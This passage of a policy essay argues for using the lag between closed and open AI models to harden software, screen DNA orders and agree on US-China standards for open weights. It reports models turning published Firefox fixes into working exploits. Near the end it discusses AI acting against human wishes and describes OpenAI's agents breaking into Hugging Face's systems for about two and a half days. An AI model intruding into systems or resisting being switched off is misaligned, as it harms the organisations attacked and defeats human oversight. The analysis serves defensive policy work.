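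*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already described what preparation could involve. It traces a chain from an ability's development to its spread, its use, the first harm and the wider damage. Most AI rules act on development or spread, while adaptation acts later, by making misuse harder to attempt, stopping attempts from succeeding, or limiting the damage when they do. The table applies these categories to two dangers, with measures suggested by Bernardi and colleagues and by Toner.

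| Aim | Attack on a hospital's network | Outbreak of an engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deter or obstruct the attempt | Cross-border police agreements; better detection of intruders | Screening of DNA orders; checks on dangerous materials |
| Stop it from succeeding | Faster repair of software flaws; AI tools for defence | Early detection; stocks of protective equipment |
| Limit the damage | Backup systems; rehearsed recovery plans | Vaccines and treatments that factories can produce quickly |

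Society already handles many dangers this way. Britain reduced pedestrian deaths with speed limits and safety campaigns, without trying to make cars scarce. But Britain took decades to act on smoking after doctors understood its harm, and an AI adaptation window may last only months.

A country that fixes security flaws in its hospitals' software is safer whatever other states do, so one uncooperative government cannot undo that protection, at least against cyberattacks.

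### Using the time

Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders was the first large trial of this idea. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software and had a head start of about five months.

The defenders found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and by 22 May, about six weeks into the window, had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws. It had told the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, about an estimated 530, and they had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Repairs may have sped up later, but at that pace the remaining 455 would have taken another nine months, and GLM-5.3 arrived within three.

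Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had an easier time because it has a professional security team. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla's engineers began with an older Claude model, watched it work and corrected their instructions. They then ran many copies at once, each searching one file for flaws. They also had to build a system to discard duplicates and track every flaw until somebody repaired it.

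Installing repairs also takes time. Aspen Digital cites a median of 43 days for organisations to resolve flaws that criminals are known to exploit, up from 32. Suppose a flaw takes 60 days to find and confirm, 30 to repair and 43 to install, for a total of 133 days. With a five-month window, a typical hospital finishes about two weeks before an open model can find the same flaw. With a four-month window, it finishes about two weeks too late. Delaying an open release by a month could therefore decide whether many hospitals are ready. Z.AI waited two weeks before openly releasing GLM-5.3, and vetted security partners used that time to evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Two weeks was long enough for a warning but not for most repairs.

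Shared warnings would save defenders from finding the same flaw separately. In July 2026 the Trump administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for reports of software flaws. Aspen Digital notes that the administration has not made clear how it would help organisations that cannot afford to act on a report. An international version would face a further difficulty, because intelligence agencies use unrepaired flaws for spying and so have a reason to keep some secret.

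For biology, the most concrete measure is screening DNA orders, which can cover the buyer as well as the sequence. A terrorist could turn to a supplier that doesn't screen, so the measure works best if every country with DNA suppliers requires it. Partial participation still helps much more than it does with weights, because each order from a supplier that doesn't screen is a new parcel that someone has to make, post and carry across a border.

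Poorer states will need help, since many run old software and have few security staff. Donors would have to pay for people as well as strong models, because Aspen Digital warns that defenders who cannot check a model's findings will get "noise without signal". Climate policy offers a precedent, since Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Rich countries would also gain, because a disease that a poor country detects late can reach them within days.

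Governments have nevertheless done little to prepare. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explain why in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Preparation needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals and companies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. They think restrictions gain a few months at most and leave society exposed if a cheaper training method suddenly appears, while preparation spreads the defences widely. They do not address the unfairness of letting a company publish a model without paying towards the defences that hospitals then need. Lawmakers could make large developers contribute, though again only the developers they can reach.

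### A common standard for open models

Preparation does not require a treaty, but governments could still agree on how developers should publish weights. In June 2026, after the Beijing summit, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper proposed in The Wire China that the United States and China begin with open models, mainly because each government can download and test the other country's models.

Loke and Casper would start with a technical working group that met regularly. If that went well, the two governments could write shared standards for high-risk open models and later agree on red lines, abilities that no developer should release. Both countries want open models to thrive, and a disaster caused by one model could turn the public against all of them. Chinese regulators have already urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more carefully, and a think tank close to the government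 has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

Inspection after release works better for checking published test results than for enforcing red lines. If both governments required developers to test altered versions of their models and publish the results, testers in each country could repeat the other's tests within weeks. Exposing a false claim would damage the company and embarrass its government. But if a model crossed a red line, inspection would reveal this only after people had copied it. A shared standard could therefore improve what companies do before release if their own governments enforced it, but foreign testers could not enforce it.

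Each government may also suspect the other of using safety rules to gain an economic advantage. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should build its own frontier open models, so that any rules would bind both countries equally. Otherwise an American proposal might look like a pretext for holding China back. Hedlin also wants American researchers to share safer methods with China, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. These steps would probably make negotiation easier, but if the safer methods did not work, the world would have two leading suppliers of open models instead of one, both publishing models that criminals could alter.

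### When attackers move faster

Preparation fails if attackers can use an ability before defenders can respond. In October 2026, Ament and colleagues showed that this can happen even after defenders have found and repaired a flaw. Mozilla publishes its security fixes before they reach all of Firefox's roughly 200 million users. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from these fixes and built attacks that worked on six recent versions of Firefox. In June, Anthropic had reported similar results with Mythos Preview, which turned about four in ten of the fixes it studied into working attacks.

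Publishing repairs creates a problem for anyone relying on the adaptation window, because each repair gives attackers a clue about machines that don't have it yet. Aspen Digital cites a tracker that puts the average time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use in an attack at under one day, compared with a median of 43 days to resolve one.

Software makers can shorten this gap by sending out the update as soon as they publish the fix, or by keeping the part that reveals the flaw private until users have the update. Browsers and phones can update automatically, but old hospital equipment often can't, so the practical defence is to keep it off the internet.

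Kapoor and Narayanan reply that free programs have searched for software flaws at a superhuman rate for years, and that defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders have full access to their own systems. They admit that the change was painful, and that for a time teenagers could take major shopping sites offline. Mozilla is more hopeful. Its *The zero-days are numbered* attributes the attackers' long advantage to their needing only one flaw, while defenders had no tools good enough to check everything. If models can now search a whole program, its makers may be able to remove most of the flaws attackers could find.

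Both replies are more convincing for large software companies than for small organisations that use their products. Even if defenders eventually win, every stronger model may begin another dangerous period, because it can find subtler flaws than the last one. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium, which supports a policy of continuous defence. But the comparison is not very reassuring, because governments have lived with malware for decades without defeating it.

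### Harms that are hard to defend against

Some victims cannot protect themselves by updating their software. Kapoor and colleagues found no easy defence against sexual images made with open models, since the tools are already on people's own devices. They suggest acting against websites that distribute the images and against models adapted to depict particular people. Those measures reduce the harm but fall far short of ending it.

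An engineered pandemic would be much worse, and here Amodei's objection is strong. An open model could become dangerous within months of a closed one, and no country can prepare a vaccine for an unknown virus in that time. But biological attackers still need materials, equipment and practical skill, as the low success rates in Hong and colleagues' trial suggest. Governments can make those harder to get. They can also invest in measures that do not depend on knowing the virus, such as masks, disease monitoring and treatments that work against many related germs.

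Most of that work takes longer than the lag between closed and open models, so it has to begin before any model has the ability. Toner argued in 2025 that it was already time to start, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. She took this as the start of the window to prepare for that danger, which would mean governments have had well over a year. The United States had repealed the executive order that included rules for DNA screening in January 2025, before the window opened.

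One successful biological attack could do terrible harm even to a well-prepared country. Biology is therefore also the area where withholding a narrow ability from a model before release makes the most sense, especially since few ordinary users would miss it.

### Dangers at the frontier

Toner does not claim that adaptation windows would help against an AI system that acts against human wishes. The window starts when a leading developer builds a model with some new ability, and it gives people time to prepare before others obtain that ability. If the new model is the danger, nobody has time to prepare. People have also long dealt with criminals who get better tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

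Bernardi and colleagues do apply their method to a slower kind of loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make better ones. Lawmakers could require a person to approve certain decisions, make companies audit their systems and protect employees who report problems. These rules would apply to users of open and closed models alike, but they depend on the AI following its instructions and on people still being able to switch it off.

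The break-in at Hugging Face shows how little warning defenders may get. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to Aspen Digital, and OpenAI did not reveal that its models were responsible until five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Stronger defences might have kept the agents out. But if a future system could defeat any network's defences, only the people deciding whether to train it could stop it beforehand.
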